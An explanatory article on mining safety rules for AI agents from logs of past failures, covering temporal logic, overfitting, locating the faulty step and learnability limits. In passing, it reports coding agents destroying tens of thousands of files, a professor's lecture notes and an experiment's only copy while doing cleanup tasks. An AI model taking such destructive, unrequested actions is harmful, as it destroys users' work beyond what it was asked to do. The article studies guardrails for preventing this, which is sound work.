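# Can safety rules mined from an AI agent's past failures capture what people intended?

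## What is a mined safety rule, and when does it match what people intended?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions (running commands, editing files, sending messages) and reading the results. Developers restrict agents with rules, and separate software checks these rules while the agent works. Developers can write a rule in advance from a description of some danger, or they can infer it from logs of earlier runs, especially runs that went wrong. A rule inferred from logs is called a mined rule. Mining is difficult because a log records what the agent did, but the rule has to capture what was wrong with it.

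In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relayed the post, which has since been deleted and is the only source for the account. The agent was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data, which included rebuilding a test environment. That environment contained Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders stored somewhere else. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the working files and deleted what was there. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, from the French site Developpez.com, adds that the agent deleted the files with a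 cleanup script it had generated itself.

A developer could conclude from that log that the agent must never delete a folder and its contents, that it must never delete anything outside the task's folder, or that it must never delete anything before making a backup. Any of these rules, properly implemented, would have stopped or at least delayed the September run, but they would have different effects on many other runs that nobody has recorded yet.

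### From a log to a formula

A trace is a record, in order, of the actions an agent or program took and what it observed. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), which introduces a small language for writing agent rules by hand, defines a trace as an alternating sequence of states and actions. The agent starts in state s₀, takes action a₀, arrives in state s₁, takes action a₁, and so on up to the last state sₙ.

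People build rules out of predicates, which are yes-or-no features of an event, such as "deletes a file" or "the file is inside the test folder". They reduce each moment of the trace to the set of predicates that are true at that moment, so any detail that no predicate covers is lost before the search for a rule begins.

What a rule catches therefore depends heavily on the choice of predicates. For example, if software computes "inside the test folder" from the text of a file's path, a file reached through a junction counts as inside, because its path begins with the test folder's name. A rule against deleting outside the folder would then have allowed the September deletion. If the software first resolves the junction to the file's real location, the same rule catches the deletion. What a rule catches also depends on how finely the log divides events. The agent deleted files through a script,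 so a log of its commands might hold a single event ("run cleanup script") for 48,218 deletions on disk.

Rules about sequences are usually written in linear temporal logic, or LTL. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025), a survey of methods for learning LTL formulas from examples, calls LTL the de facto standard for reactive systems, which are systems that keep responding to their surroundings. LTL adds a few time operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if–then" (→). The three candidate rules need only two of these time operators, G for "always" and W for "weak until".

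| Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| G ¬recursive_delete | Always not: at no step does the agent delete a folder with its contents. |
| G (delete → inside_folder) | Always, if the agent deletes something, then that thing lies inside the task's folder. |
| ¬delete W backup | No deletion before a backup. |

The last formula uses the weak version of "until". The ordinary version, "p until q", is true of a trace if q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it. The weak version also accepts a trace in which q never holds, as long as p holds throughout, so an agent that neither deletes nor backs up anything complies. But the formula no longer restricts deletions once any backup has happened. An agent that copies one folder at step 3 and wipes a different one at step 40 therefore also complies, which is probably not what the developer meant.

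People then judge the traces. A violating trace is one they judge to have broken the property they had in mind, and a safe trace is one they judge acceptable. Much of the literature speaks of positive and negative examples instead, which is confusing because the same log entry would be positive in one field and negative in another. Neider and Roy use "positive" for desired behaviour, while an engineer testing a detector of dangerous commands uses it for a danger found.

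### Safety properties and bad prefixes

"Safety" here has a technical meaning that predates AI agents and is narrower than the everyday one. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of claim that one might want to prove about a program. A safety property states that something will not happen, while a liveness property states that something must happen, for instance that the program eventually finishes. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

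*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a formal definition of a safety property. It models a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of runs. Let σ be a run, σᵢ its first i states, and β any continuation. A property P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢ followed by β is outside P for every β. In other words, a run that breaks the property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. Kupferman and Vardi (2013) call such a σᵢ a bad prefix, so a safety property is one for which every violation has a bad prefix.

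All three formulas in the table are safety properties. *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2016) gives an example that is not, G (req → F res), where F means "eventually". It says that every request is eventually followed by a response. This formula has no bad prefix, because however long a request has gone unanswered, the response could still come at the next step. Adding a deadline, such as "within ten steps", makes it a safety property, because once the deadline passes without a response, nothing that happens later can satisfy the formula.

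Failures are useful for learning safety rules because a finite log can prove that an agent violated a safety property. The log of the September deletion proves the violation by the point where the agent destroyed the first live file, so a learner can ignore everything the agent did later. Any candidate rule that allows the actions up to that point is wrong. A safe log is weaker evidence in one respect, because it shows only that the agent had done nothing irreparable by the time the recording stopped.

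A label usually applies to the whole trace, so it shows that the trace contains a bad prefix but not where that prefix ends. A rule meant to block must also act before the prefix is complete. As *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) points out, a mechanism that only watches a program's steps has too little information to predict which steps might come next. In the September run, software that checked only the agent's commands would have had its last chance to intervene when the agent launched the script, before any file was missing.

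Safety properties also don't require an agent to accomplish anything, so an agent that does nothing satisfies every formula in the table. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and what people want from an agent nearly always has both parts. For example, they want it to rebuild the test environment (liveness) without destroying anything along the way (safety). A blocking rule can enforce only the safety part, and it can easily interfere with the liveness part.

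### What "intended" means

The intended property is the division of all possible traces into acceptable and unacceptable that the responsible people would endorse on reflection. Nobody has a list or formula for this division. We learn about it one trace at a time, by showing people what the agent did and the relevant circumstances, then asking whether it was acceptable. The definition includes "on reflection" because first answers can be hasty and people may not have considered a case until it comes up.

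The definition also makes the property relative to a particular group of people in a particular setting. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that adjusts medication dosages automatically. A hospital that requires strict human oversight may consider this unsafe, while a research laboratory may permit the same actions to speed up trials.

People who label traces therefore disagree, sometimes because one of them has mislabeled a trace and sometimes because they intend different properties. Neider and Roy describe methods that allow for mislabeling by looking for the formula that misclassifies the smallest share of the examples, whereas earlier methods required a perfect fit. This makes sense if each trace has one correct label that somebody occasionally gets wrong, but much less sense for the hospital and the laboratory, which intend different properties and are both labeling correctly.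 A learner that pools their labels may well produce a rule that neither would accept.

Even when everyone agrees on a label, it records that a run was wrong but not why. Everyone who heard about the September run presumably thought it a failure, but the label doesn't show whether it was wrong because the files were in use, because the developer had not asked for their deletion, or because they could not be recovered. Commenters on Reddit focused on the missing remote backups. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* reported that Claude, asked to renumber pages, had deleted the current syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox but still published a warning. If deletion were wrong only when it is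 irreversible, he would have had little to warn about except how close he came to losing the files. And if a synchronised copy counts as a backup, this run would not have broken the rule "no deletion before a backup".

### Too broad, too narrow, or right by luck

A mined rule can depart from the intended property in two ways. It is too broad if it blocks many safe traces (false alarms) and too narrow if it lets through many violating ones (misses). Two further user reports from OpenAI's forum, about its coding agent Codex, help to show the difference. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user who had asked Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project folder describes losing about 700 GB from across the C: drive. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a command meant to delete one small temporary folder appears to have emptied the workspace, most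 plausibly because the folder's name was lost when one command-line program passed the command to another.

The rule "never delete outside the project folder" is too narrow, because it catches the first of these cases but misses the second, where everything destroyed was inside the folder. "Never delete a folder with its contents" catches both but is too broad, because it also blocks the command the agent in the second case was trying to run, which would have removed a temporary folder without anyone objecting. The intended command and the one that apparently ran differ only in their target, so the intended one is a near miss, meaning a safe trace that differs from a failure in only one relevant respect.

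A third possible outcome is a wrong rule that makes no errors on the recorded traces. The two Codex reports and the September deletion all come from Windows machines. Suppose the developer's safe traces happen to come from Linux. Then the rule "never delete a folder with its contents on Windows" blocks every recorded failure and no recorded safe run. But it would let an agent erase somebody's work on Linux and would block even harmless cleanups on Windows.

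Windows is an incidental feature, meaning that it is present in the recorded failures but is not why they were wrong. The rule based on it is spurious because it fits the recorded traces but does not hold in general. Windows did help cause at least two of the failures, through its junctions and its chain of command-line programs, so an engineer looking for causes might accept the rule. But what caused a failure is different from why it was wrong, and a log contains much more information about the cause. Since many rules fit any one set of failures, agreement with the record is weak evidence that a rule has identified why those failures were wrong.

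### Rules written by hand

AgentSpec shows what people can do without mining. Each of its rules has a trigger (the event that activates the rule), a set of predicates, and an enforcement, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, have the model re-examine its plan, or carry out a prepared action. The rule applies when the trigger occurs and all the predicates are true. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The rule makes the agent ask for confirmation before any transfer to someone who is not a verified family member. Mining could have produced a different rule from the same situation. If every acceptable transfer in the log went to "Bob", a rule that allows transfers to anyone with that name would fit the log perfectly, but it would also allow a transfer to a new employee called Bob.

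In the paper's tests on simulated household robots, pouring a mug of water onto a laptop is a violation, but pouring it onto a houseplant is fine. The hand-written rule stops the agent from pouring unless the target is on a list of objects that may get wet, so any harmless target that the rule's author forgot becomes a false alarm. With rules of this kind, the share of hazardous instructions that the robot carried out fell to zero in all ten hazard categories, from as much as 78.57% for breaking and dropping things. The robot's success rate on safe tasks also fell, from 58.62% to 54.26%. False alarms probably caused some of that drop, though the paper does not break it down.

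False alarms are easier to see in the tests on a coding agent, where Wang and colleagues wrote rules for 25 categories of risky code and then inspected each program that the rules flagged. Of the 333 flagged programs, they judged 58 harmless and let them run. Those 58 were all the programs flagged in four of the categories. They included 24 flagged for unsafe deserialization, which means rebuilding program objects from stored data, a known way to introduce hostile code. In the case that the paper describes, the script was unpacking data it had defined itself. The rule detected the technique, but the harm depended on where the data came from. The people who wrote these rules knew the danger and were working from a detailed description of it.

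Writing rules this way is slow, and it only works if somebody has thought of the danger. Neider and Roy call writing specifications by hand tedious and error-prone, and report that the shortage of specifications is widely regarded as a major bottleneck in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. This makes it appealing to infer rules instead. Researchers first inferred program invariants (conditions that stay true throughout a run), then fuller specifications from program behaviour, and now rules from agent logs. The first example in Lamport's paper, a buffer with room for b messages, shows how an inferred rule can differ from a proved one. Lamport proved from the program's text that the number of messages always stays between 0 and b. Someone who had only recordings of the program, in which the buffer happened never to hold more than three messages, could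 have proposed 3 as the limit.

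## Why do many different rules fit the same failures?

If Lamport's buffer never held more than three messages in any recording, a limit of 4 or 50 fits the recordings as well as a limit of 3 does. Many more rules fit the log of an agent's failure, because each event has many features and a rule can mention any combination of them.

### One failure and 31 rules

Suppose a developer has a record of one bad event with five features: the agent deleted files, did not ask for confirmation, went outside its workspace (the folder set aside for the task), used a script, and acted at night. Consider only rules that list one or more of these features and forbid any event that has all the listed ones. Every such rule would have blocked the recorded event. A rule can include or leave out each feature, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Leaving out all five would forbid everything, so 31 rules remain.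 With 20 recorded features, the same count gives 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 rules.

This is still a narrow class of rules. More generally, a rule can forbid any set of the 32 possible combinations of features. The failure shows only that its own combination must be forbidden. Each of the other 31 could be forbidden or allowed, so 2³¹ rules, or about 2.1 billion, fit the failure.

These rules agree about the recorded failure but disagree about what the agent may do next. Consider three later deletions:

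- At 3 p.m., without asking, the agent uses a single command to delete a colleague's folder outside the workspace.
- At 2 a.m., after the user has confirmed, the agent runs a script that clears temporary files inside the workspace.
- At 11 a.m., after the user has confirmed, the agent runs a script that clears old downloads outside the workspace.

Four of the 31 rules treat them as follows.

| Rule | Colleague's folder | Temporary files | Old downloads |
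|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion outside the workspace | blocks | allows | blocks |
| No deletion without confirmation | blocks | allows | allows |
| No deletion through a script | allows | blocks | blocks |
| No deletion at night | allows | blocks | allows |

No two rows are the same. Most people would probably object only to the loss of the colleague's folder, which matches the rule about confirmation. A company that never lets agents delete anything outside the workspace, even with the user's confirmation, would choose the rule about the workspace instead. Judgments on further traces can eliminate rival rules, but the failure itself gives no reason to choose one over another. Recording the same failure repeatedly doesn't help either. If the agent runs the same cleanup script every night, a hundred records of it will have the same five features, and all 31 rules will fit every record.

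### Preferring the smallest formula

Methods for learning LTL formulas face the same surplus of candidates and usually choose the shortest. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, call this task passive learning. The algorithm receives a finite set of safe traces and a finite set of violating traces, and returns a smallest consistent formula, where "consistent" means true of every safe trace and false of every violating one. A formula's size is the number of different subformulas it contains, so G ¬delete has size 3 (delete, ¬delete and the whole formula). The learning is passive because the algorithm cannot request more traces.

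Their algorithm starts with size n = 1. It builds a statement in propositional logic that can be true only if some LTL formula of size n is consistent with the traces. It then runs a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make such a statement true. If the solver finds a solution, that solution contains the LTL formula. If there is no solution, the algorithm tries size n + 1. The first formula it finds is therefore as small as possible.

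Without the requirement of smallness the task would be trivial. Take any safe trace u and any violating trace v, find the first step at which they differ, and write a formula φ(u,v) that describes what u has at that step and v does not. This needs only the operator X, "next", to count steps (X p is true if p holds at the next step). Then combine the formulas:

⋁ᵤ ⋀ᵥ φ(u,v)

A run is acceptable if it has every feature that distinguishes at least one safe trace u from the violating traces. Every safe trace passes because it meets its own conditions. Every violating trace fails because, for every u, it lacks at least one of the required features.

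Four short traces show the problem with this construction. In one safe trace, the agent lists the files, asks, and then deletes. In the other, it asks and then deletes. The two violating traces are the same except that the agent never asks. The construction gives (list ∧ X ask) ∨ ask, which requires the agent to begin by asking, or by listing and then asking. This rule classifies all four traces correctly. But it blocks an agent that first opens a configuration file and then lists, asks and deletes, because neither safe trace began that way. It also allows an agent that asks about one folder and then deletes five. With 100 safe and 100 violating traces, the formula can contain 10,000 of these comparisons and is little more than a copy of the log. Neider and Gavran call this overfitting, which means fitting accidental details of the examples as well as any pattern in them.

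The smallest formula consistent with the four traces is F ask, "the agent asks at some point", with size 2. It correctly allows the run that begins with the configuration file, but it also allows an agent to delete everything first and ask afterwards. The developer probably wanted ¬delete W ask, "no deletion before asking", but that has size 4, so the search stops before reaching it. F ask is also not a safety property, because an agent that hasn't asked yet could still ask later, so software enforcing it would never intervene.

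Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Beyond the Bools*, ran into this problem with FrozenLake, a simple game in which a player crosses a grid to a goal without stepping into holes. The smallest formula that separated successful from failed games was often just "eventually reach the goal", which doesn't mention holes, so they searched for both a smallest liveness formula and a smallest safety formula. From two successful and two failed games, they obtained the safety formula "never move up", which has size 3. The right rule, "never stand on any of the three holes", has size 7 if each comparison of positions counts as one predicate. A player program built from the shorter rule walked straight down into a hole, and the search produced the right rule only after two such falls had been added to the sample.

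### When smallness helps

Neider and Gavran say they prefer small formulas because people find them easier to understand. That is a good reason to want a small formula, but it isn't evidence that the formula is correct. A better argument for correctness is that there are far fewer short formulas than long ones, so a short formula is less likely to fit a large and varied set of traces by coincidence. This argument depends on how varied the traces are as much as on how many there are.

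In the example with five features, suppose that the developer wants to forbid unconfirmed deletion. The rule G ¬(delete ∧ unconfirmed) has size 5. Suppose also that the safe traces include confirmed deletions and unconfirmed actions that delete nothing, so banning either feature alone would block a safe trace. If all the safe traces come from office hours, G ¬night also fits every trace and has size 3, so the search returns this smaller rule, which bans working at night. One safe trace from the night would rule it out. Preferring small rules helps when the incidental features vary among the safe traces. Otherwise, it can easily favour incidental features, because one of them is shorter to state than a combination of two relevant ones.

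Kouteili and colleagues' results on a second game, CliffWalking, show how little the number of traces can matter. The player has to walk around a cliff. The researchers first mined rules from a fixed layout with a cliff one row high, so "in the bottom row" and "below the top of the cliff" described the same squares. The mined rule referred to the bottom row. Programs built from it won 17 of 50 games on boards of varying size with cliffs up to three rows high, and they won the same 17 whether the researchers had used the smallest number of traces or five times as many. When the researchers mined from varied boards instead, the programs won all 50. These are toy games with perfectly clean records, so finding the right rule is unlikely to be easier with logs from real agents.

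Even when the traces are varied, the smallest formula may not be unique. Neider and Gavran note that several formulas of the same minimal size can fit the same traces but mean different things, and their method does not rank them. It can produce other formulas that fit on request, so a developer can compare some of them before choosing. A formula's size also depends on how the developer has defined the predicates. If the log has a single predicate for unconfirmed deletion, the rule the developer wants shrinks from size 5 to size 3 and ties with the ban on working at night, even though the agent and the failure are the same.

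### What the predicates leave out

A poor choice of predicates can also make the right rule impossible to express. Suppose the log has a predicate for saving a file but none for whether the save replaces something. In one run the agent saves a new report, and in another it saves an empty file over the only copy of a manuscript. If the runs are otherwise alike, the log contains the same sequence of predicates for both. The truth of an LTL formula depends only on that sequence, so every formula is either true of both runs or false of both. Any rule that blocks the overwrite will therefore also block saving the new report.

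More data cannot fix this. Suppose the developer collects 40 harmless saves and three destructive ones, all with the same sequence of predicates. A method that requires a perfect fit will find no formula. The methods Neider and Roy describe for mislabeled data would allow all 43 saves, because that misclassifies only three traces, while blocking them all would misclassify 40. These methods would treat the three failures the developer cares about as labeling mistakes.

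Real agent runs contain harms that simple predicates miss. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, audited 2,518 runs and found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. Searching for suspicious text patterns, a way to compute predicates that takes little compute, missed 77% of the unsafe actions. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Clearing a directory is often harmless, but it was wrong here because no other copy existed. A developer would need a predicate for whether another copy exists, and the command itself does not contain that information. The run also counted as a success because the agent completed its task, so a developer who collected only failed runs would have missed it.

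Predicates can also be too fine-grained. Kouteili and colleagues repeated their mining using the individual binary digits of each coordinate as predicates, instead of comparisons such as "the player's position equals the hole's position". The digits contain the same information about positions, but the mined rules became statements such as "eventually digit 1 of x is true", which don't usefully describe the game. Expressing "standing on a hole" by comparing digits one by one takes a long formula, so the mining presumably picked shorter formulas about digits that happened to differ between the successful and the failed games.

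### Finding the step that went wrong

In the five-feature example, the developer knew which event was bad, but a label on a whole trace does not identify it. In the September deletion, the mistake could have been writing a cleanup script that did not check for junctions, launching it without a trial run, or deleting the first live file. Each possibility points to different features and so to different rules. If a log has 30 steps with five features each and any step might be to blame, there are up to 30 × 31 = 930 rules of the simple kind counted above, instead of 31.

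Researchers are increasingly trying to find the faulty step automatically. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines this step and introduces a benchmark for finding it, called Who&When. A step is a decisive error if replacing its action with a correct one, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. Failure here means that a team of agents did not complete its task, rather than that it broke a safety rule, but the faulty step is similarly hard to find in both cases. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling 184 failed runs, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs and the exact step in only 14.2%.

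Methods have improved considerably since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to work out how steps depended on the results of earlier ones, pick out suspicious steps, and trace where each error came from and what it affected. The model then judged which correction would have saved the run. This method found the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When failures. Results on other collections vary widely, as the table shows. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier to rank steps by the words and character sequences in them. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected long runs in which the faulty step came a median of 48 steps before the end.

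| Failed runs | Exact step found | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro (errors inserted deliberately) | 90.9% | Duan and colleagues |
| Who&When | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| Computer use | 32.3% | Best of six language models tested by Rahman and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | 27.1% | Duan and colleagues |
| Software engineering | 26.8% | Best of six language models tested by Rahman and colleagues |
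| LongRCA Bench | 24.1% | Zhang, Feng and colleagues |

Who&When Pro stands apart because its makers created the failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes how they took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the runs that then failed. This gives reliable labels, but an inserted error may be easier to recognise than one an agent makes itself. Run length and the amount of training data also explain some of the gap. Runs in Who&When Pro average about six steps, against 27 in TraceElephant, and Duan and colleagues had far more Who&When Pro runs to train on.

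Two of their further results suggest that the classifier relies partly on incidental features. It still found 86.8% of the inserted errors with the content words masked, so it can find most of them without information about what a step was about. On agent frameworks that were not in its training data, it found the error in 49.0% of runs, while always choosing the last step would have scored 49.4%. A tool for locating the fault can evidently overfit much as a mined rule can.

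Stronger language models are not reliably better at attributing failures. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested one method with five recent models on the longer Who&When runs. Accuracy ranged from 22.4% to 31.0%, with no clear relation to the models' general ability. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also reports no clear relation when researchers simply show a model the log and ask what caused the failure.

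The task is hard partly because the consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this downstream contamination. For example, if an agent passes a plausible but wrong value to a tool and then produces a series of error messages and retries, a method that scores each step separately picks the last retry as the mistake. The paper's method passes suspicion back from later steps to the earlier ones they depend on. It found the exact step in 47.6% of the shorter Who&When runs and 34.5% of the longer ones, without training on labels for individual steps.

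Rahman and colleagues found that in software engineering, a step that followed a correct step was wrong 3.0% of the time, while a step that followed a wrong one was wrong 40.4% of the time. Failed logs therefore fill up with repeated commands and rejected actions. A miner that looks for what failed runs have in common could easily produce the rule "never repeat a failed command", which fits the logs but has little to do with why the runs went wrong. About a third of the faulty actions in their data were new mistakes rather than consequences of earlier ones, compared with about two thirds for faulty reasoning. Predicates that describe only commands and files cannot express mistakes in reasoning.

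Getting close to the faulty step is also less useful for mining than for debugging. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of the software-engineering runs but came within three steps in 48.7%. An engineer reading the log can find the faulty step from a nearby one, but a program that extracts features from the nearby step will get the features of the wrong event.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that low scores partly reflect benchmarks that accept only one answer. The experts recruited for the study disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases, often for good reasons. One analyst may think that the agents should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting by writing code. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed much more often (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement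 and 0 is what chance would produce), but they were answering a stricter question, because a step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. The paper is probably right that the benchmarks understate what the models can do. But the experts' disagreement is a problem for rule mining, because two competent analysts could extract different rules from the same log before any learning algorithm has started.

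About 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied had no single turning point, and the failure built up gradually. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) likewise notes that failures in complex tasks often come from several errors that compound. None of the 31 rules in the first example could properly describe such a run, because each forbids a single event. A suitable rule would have to describe how several steps combine, and there are far more possible rules of that kind.

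## Can a rule be learned from failures alone, without examples of safe behaviour?

If a developer has only failures, the rule "forbid everything" always fits them, because it blocks every violating trace. A search for the smallest consistent LTL formula returns this rule as "false", which holds for no trace, so an agent restricted by it could not do anything. Neider and Roy note that with only safe traces, the smallest formula is "true", which holds for every trace and so allows everything.

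At the other extreme, a rule can forbid exactly the recorded failures. Such a rule also fits the data, but it stops only an agent that repeats an old run step for step. A useful rule lies between these extremes, and the failures alone don't determine where.

Research on learning formulas from one kind of example has mostly dealt with cases where examples of failure are missing. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why they often are. A medical device or self-driving car may not produce a violating trace until someone gets hurt, and people who can only run a finished system can record only what it does. None of the 13 methods that Neider and Roy compare learns from failures alone. Two learn from safe traces alone, and the other 11 need both safe and violating traces.

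Developers who mine agent failures have the opposite problem, because they lack examples of safe behaviour. The rules in *AgentGuard* (2026), for example, come from 461 traces of coding agents, all of them failures. Safe behaviour is presumably common in agent logs, but someone has to judge a run before it counts as a safe trace, and people tend to look only at runs that somebody complained about. Completing the task doesn't show that a run was safe, since the agent that cleared the only copy of an experiment also completed its task.

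### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner can work out a language after hearing only correct sentences. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the research that followed. In Gold's model a language is a set of strings, so his result also applies to the set of traces that a safety rule forbids, with failures taking the place of correct sentences.

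The learner receives an endless stream of failures, in which every trace that the true rule forbids appears at least once, in any order and with any repetitions. After each failure, the learner guesses a rule. It succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again, though it doesn't have to detect when this happens. A family of rules is learnable if a single learner succeeds for every rule in the family, on every possible stream. Gold proved that a family is not learnable if the sets of traces its rules forbid include every finite set and at least one infinite set.

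*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a version of the proof that needs only an endless chain of sets, each contained in the next, and their union. Safety rules easily form such a chain. For example, rule 1 could be "no deletion at step 1", rule 2 "no deletion in the first two steps", and so on. Each rule forbids every trace the previous one forbids, and more. The union of these sets of forbidden traces is exactly what the rule "no deletion ever" forbids, because every deletion happens at some numbered step.

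An adversary can defeat any proposed learner for this whole family. The adversary first shows failures in which the agent deletes something at step 1, until the learner guesses rule 1. Then the adversary adds failures in which the first deletion comes at step 2, until the learner guesses rule 2. The earlier failures also break rule 2, so the stream is still proper for rule 2. The adversary then does the same for rule 3, rule 4 and so on.

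If the learner gets stuck at some stage, say stage 7, the adversary keeps showing failures that break rule 7, and the learner never learns that rule. If it never gets stuck, it changes its guess infinitely often. As long as the adversary eventually includes every possible trace, this stream is a complete list of the failures under "no deletion ever", yet the learner never settles on that rule.

The difficulty also arises with a finite log. If the latest first deletion in any recorded failure came at step 40, then "no deletion in the first 40 steps" and "no deletion ever" both fit the log. If the learner chooses "ever" and is wrong, no later failure can correct it, because a rule that is too broad also forbids every later failure. A single safe trace with its first deletion at step 41 would show that the 40-step rule is correct. With both failures and safe traces, the whole family of rules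 becomes easy to learn. The learner guesses "ever" until it sees a safe trace that contains a deletion. From then on, it guesses that the ban ends one step before the earliest first deletion in any safe trace.

Johnson stresses that the theorem applies to every learner, including one that prefers simpler rules and one that treats the absence of some type of failure as a sign that the behaviour is acceptable. A developer might likewise assume that late deletions are fine because nobody has reported one, but the adversary can still defeat a learner that makes this inference.

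The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because Gold's standard gives the learner unlimited time but requires exactly the right rule on every stream, however contrived. Johnson compares the theorem with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no calculator can compute every arithmetic truth but causes no trouble for real calculators. A developer may accept a rule that misjudges one trace in a thousand. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, writes that the limitations of Gold's definition help motivate the later "probably approximately correct" model, which tolerates small errors on randomly drawn examples.

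Tolerating errors doesn't make up for the missing safe traces, however. A developer who has only failures can estimate how many violating traces a rule misses but not how many safe ones it blocks, so a rule that forbids everything would score perfectly.

### When failures are enough

In 1980 Dana Angluin found a condition, based on what she called telltales, that separates learnable families of rules from unlearnable ones. A telltale for a rule is a finite set of failures that the rule forbids, such that no narrower rule in the family forbids all of them. In symbols, if V is the set of traces that the rule forbids, a finite set T ⊆ V is a telltale if no rule in the family has a forbidden set V′ with T ⊆ V′ ⊊ V.

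The learner guesses the first rule on a list that forbids every failure seen so far and whose telltale has already appeared. Suppose it settles on a rule that forbids V, while the true rule forbids V*. All the failures in V* eventually appear, so V* ⊆ V. V's telltale T has appeared too, so T ⊆ V*. By the definition of a telltale, V* can't be strictly smaller than V, so the two rules are the same. Lange and colleagues explain that every learnable family has telltales, and that a family with telltales is learnable if a program can list each telltale's members.

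In the chain of deletion rules, "no deletion ever" has no telltale, because for any finite set of failures, some narrower rule also forbids them all. If every failure in the set has its first deletion by step 40, for example, rule 40 is enough. But in a finite family of rules, every rule has a telltale. For each narrower rule, we can pick one failure that the broader rule forbids and the narrower one allows. These failures form a finite set, and no narrower rule forbids all of them.

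Limiting formula size makes the family finite, which removes Gold's obstacle but still leaves a great many rules. Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, note that the number of LTL formulas up to size k is exponential in k. In the version of LTL they study, with two letters and no "until", each extra unit of size eventually multiplies the number by about seven.

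This still assumes that the true rule is in the family and that every failure in its telltale occurs and gets logged. The mathematical setup guarantees that those failures eventually appear in the stream. In practice, if the telltale for a rule about wiping databases includes a wiped production database, someone's production database has to be wiped before the learner can find the rule.

Developers also tend to keep a collection of rules instead of a single one. Lange and colleagues report that if each trace breaks only finitely many rules in a family, then the family is learnable, and so are collections of up to k of its rules, for any fixed k. Without a limit on the number of rules, the collections may not be learnable. For example, one family contains "forbid everything" and, for every possible trace, a rule that forbids just that trace. Each trace breaks only two of these rules, so the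 family is learnable. But collections of any finite size can forbid any finite set of traces, or all traces, and Gold proved that this kind of family is unlearnable. A developer who adds a new rule after every incident, without limit, can therefore end up at one of the same two extremes, a list of past incidents or a ban on everything.

### Near misses and varied failures

The earlier failure with five features (deletion, no confirmation, outside the workspace, through a script, at night) shows what the missing traces contribute. Each of the 31 candidate rules lists one or more of these features and forbids events that have all the features it lists, so a longer list makes a narrower rule. Suppose people want to forbid deletion without confirmation. The table starts with the recorded failure and adds five traces that each differ from it in one feature.

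| Trace | Judgment | What it shows about the rule's list | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded failure | violating | Any of the five features may be on it. | 31 |
| Same, but the user confirmed | safe | "No confirmation" is on it. | 16 |
| Same, but the agent only read the files | safe | "Deletes" is on it. | 8 |
| Same, but inside the workspace | violating | "Outside the workspace" is not on it. | 4 |
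| Same, but with a single command | violating | "Script" is not on it. | 2 |
| Same, but in the afternoon | violating | "Night" is not on it. | 1 |

The two safe traces are near misses. They eliminate only rules that are too broad, which would have blocked acceptable behaviour. The eight rules that survive cause no false alarms, but seven of them are too narrow and would miss some unconfirmed deletions, such as those in the afternoon. The additional failures are varied enough to eliminate these seven.

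One well-chosen failure can rule out as many rules as several others. An unconfirmed deletion inside the workspace, made with a single command in the afternoon, shares only two features with the original failure, so it alone reduces the eight rules to one.

Routine safe work helps much less than near misses. If an event has none of the five features, no candidate rule would have blocked it, so all 31 remain. A script that reads files outside the workspace at night, after the user has confirmed, eliminates only seven. Repeating either kind of event eliminates no more rules, so a thousand such runs can eliminate fewer than two near misses.

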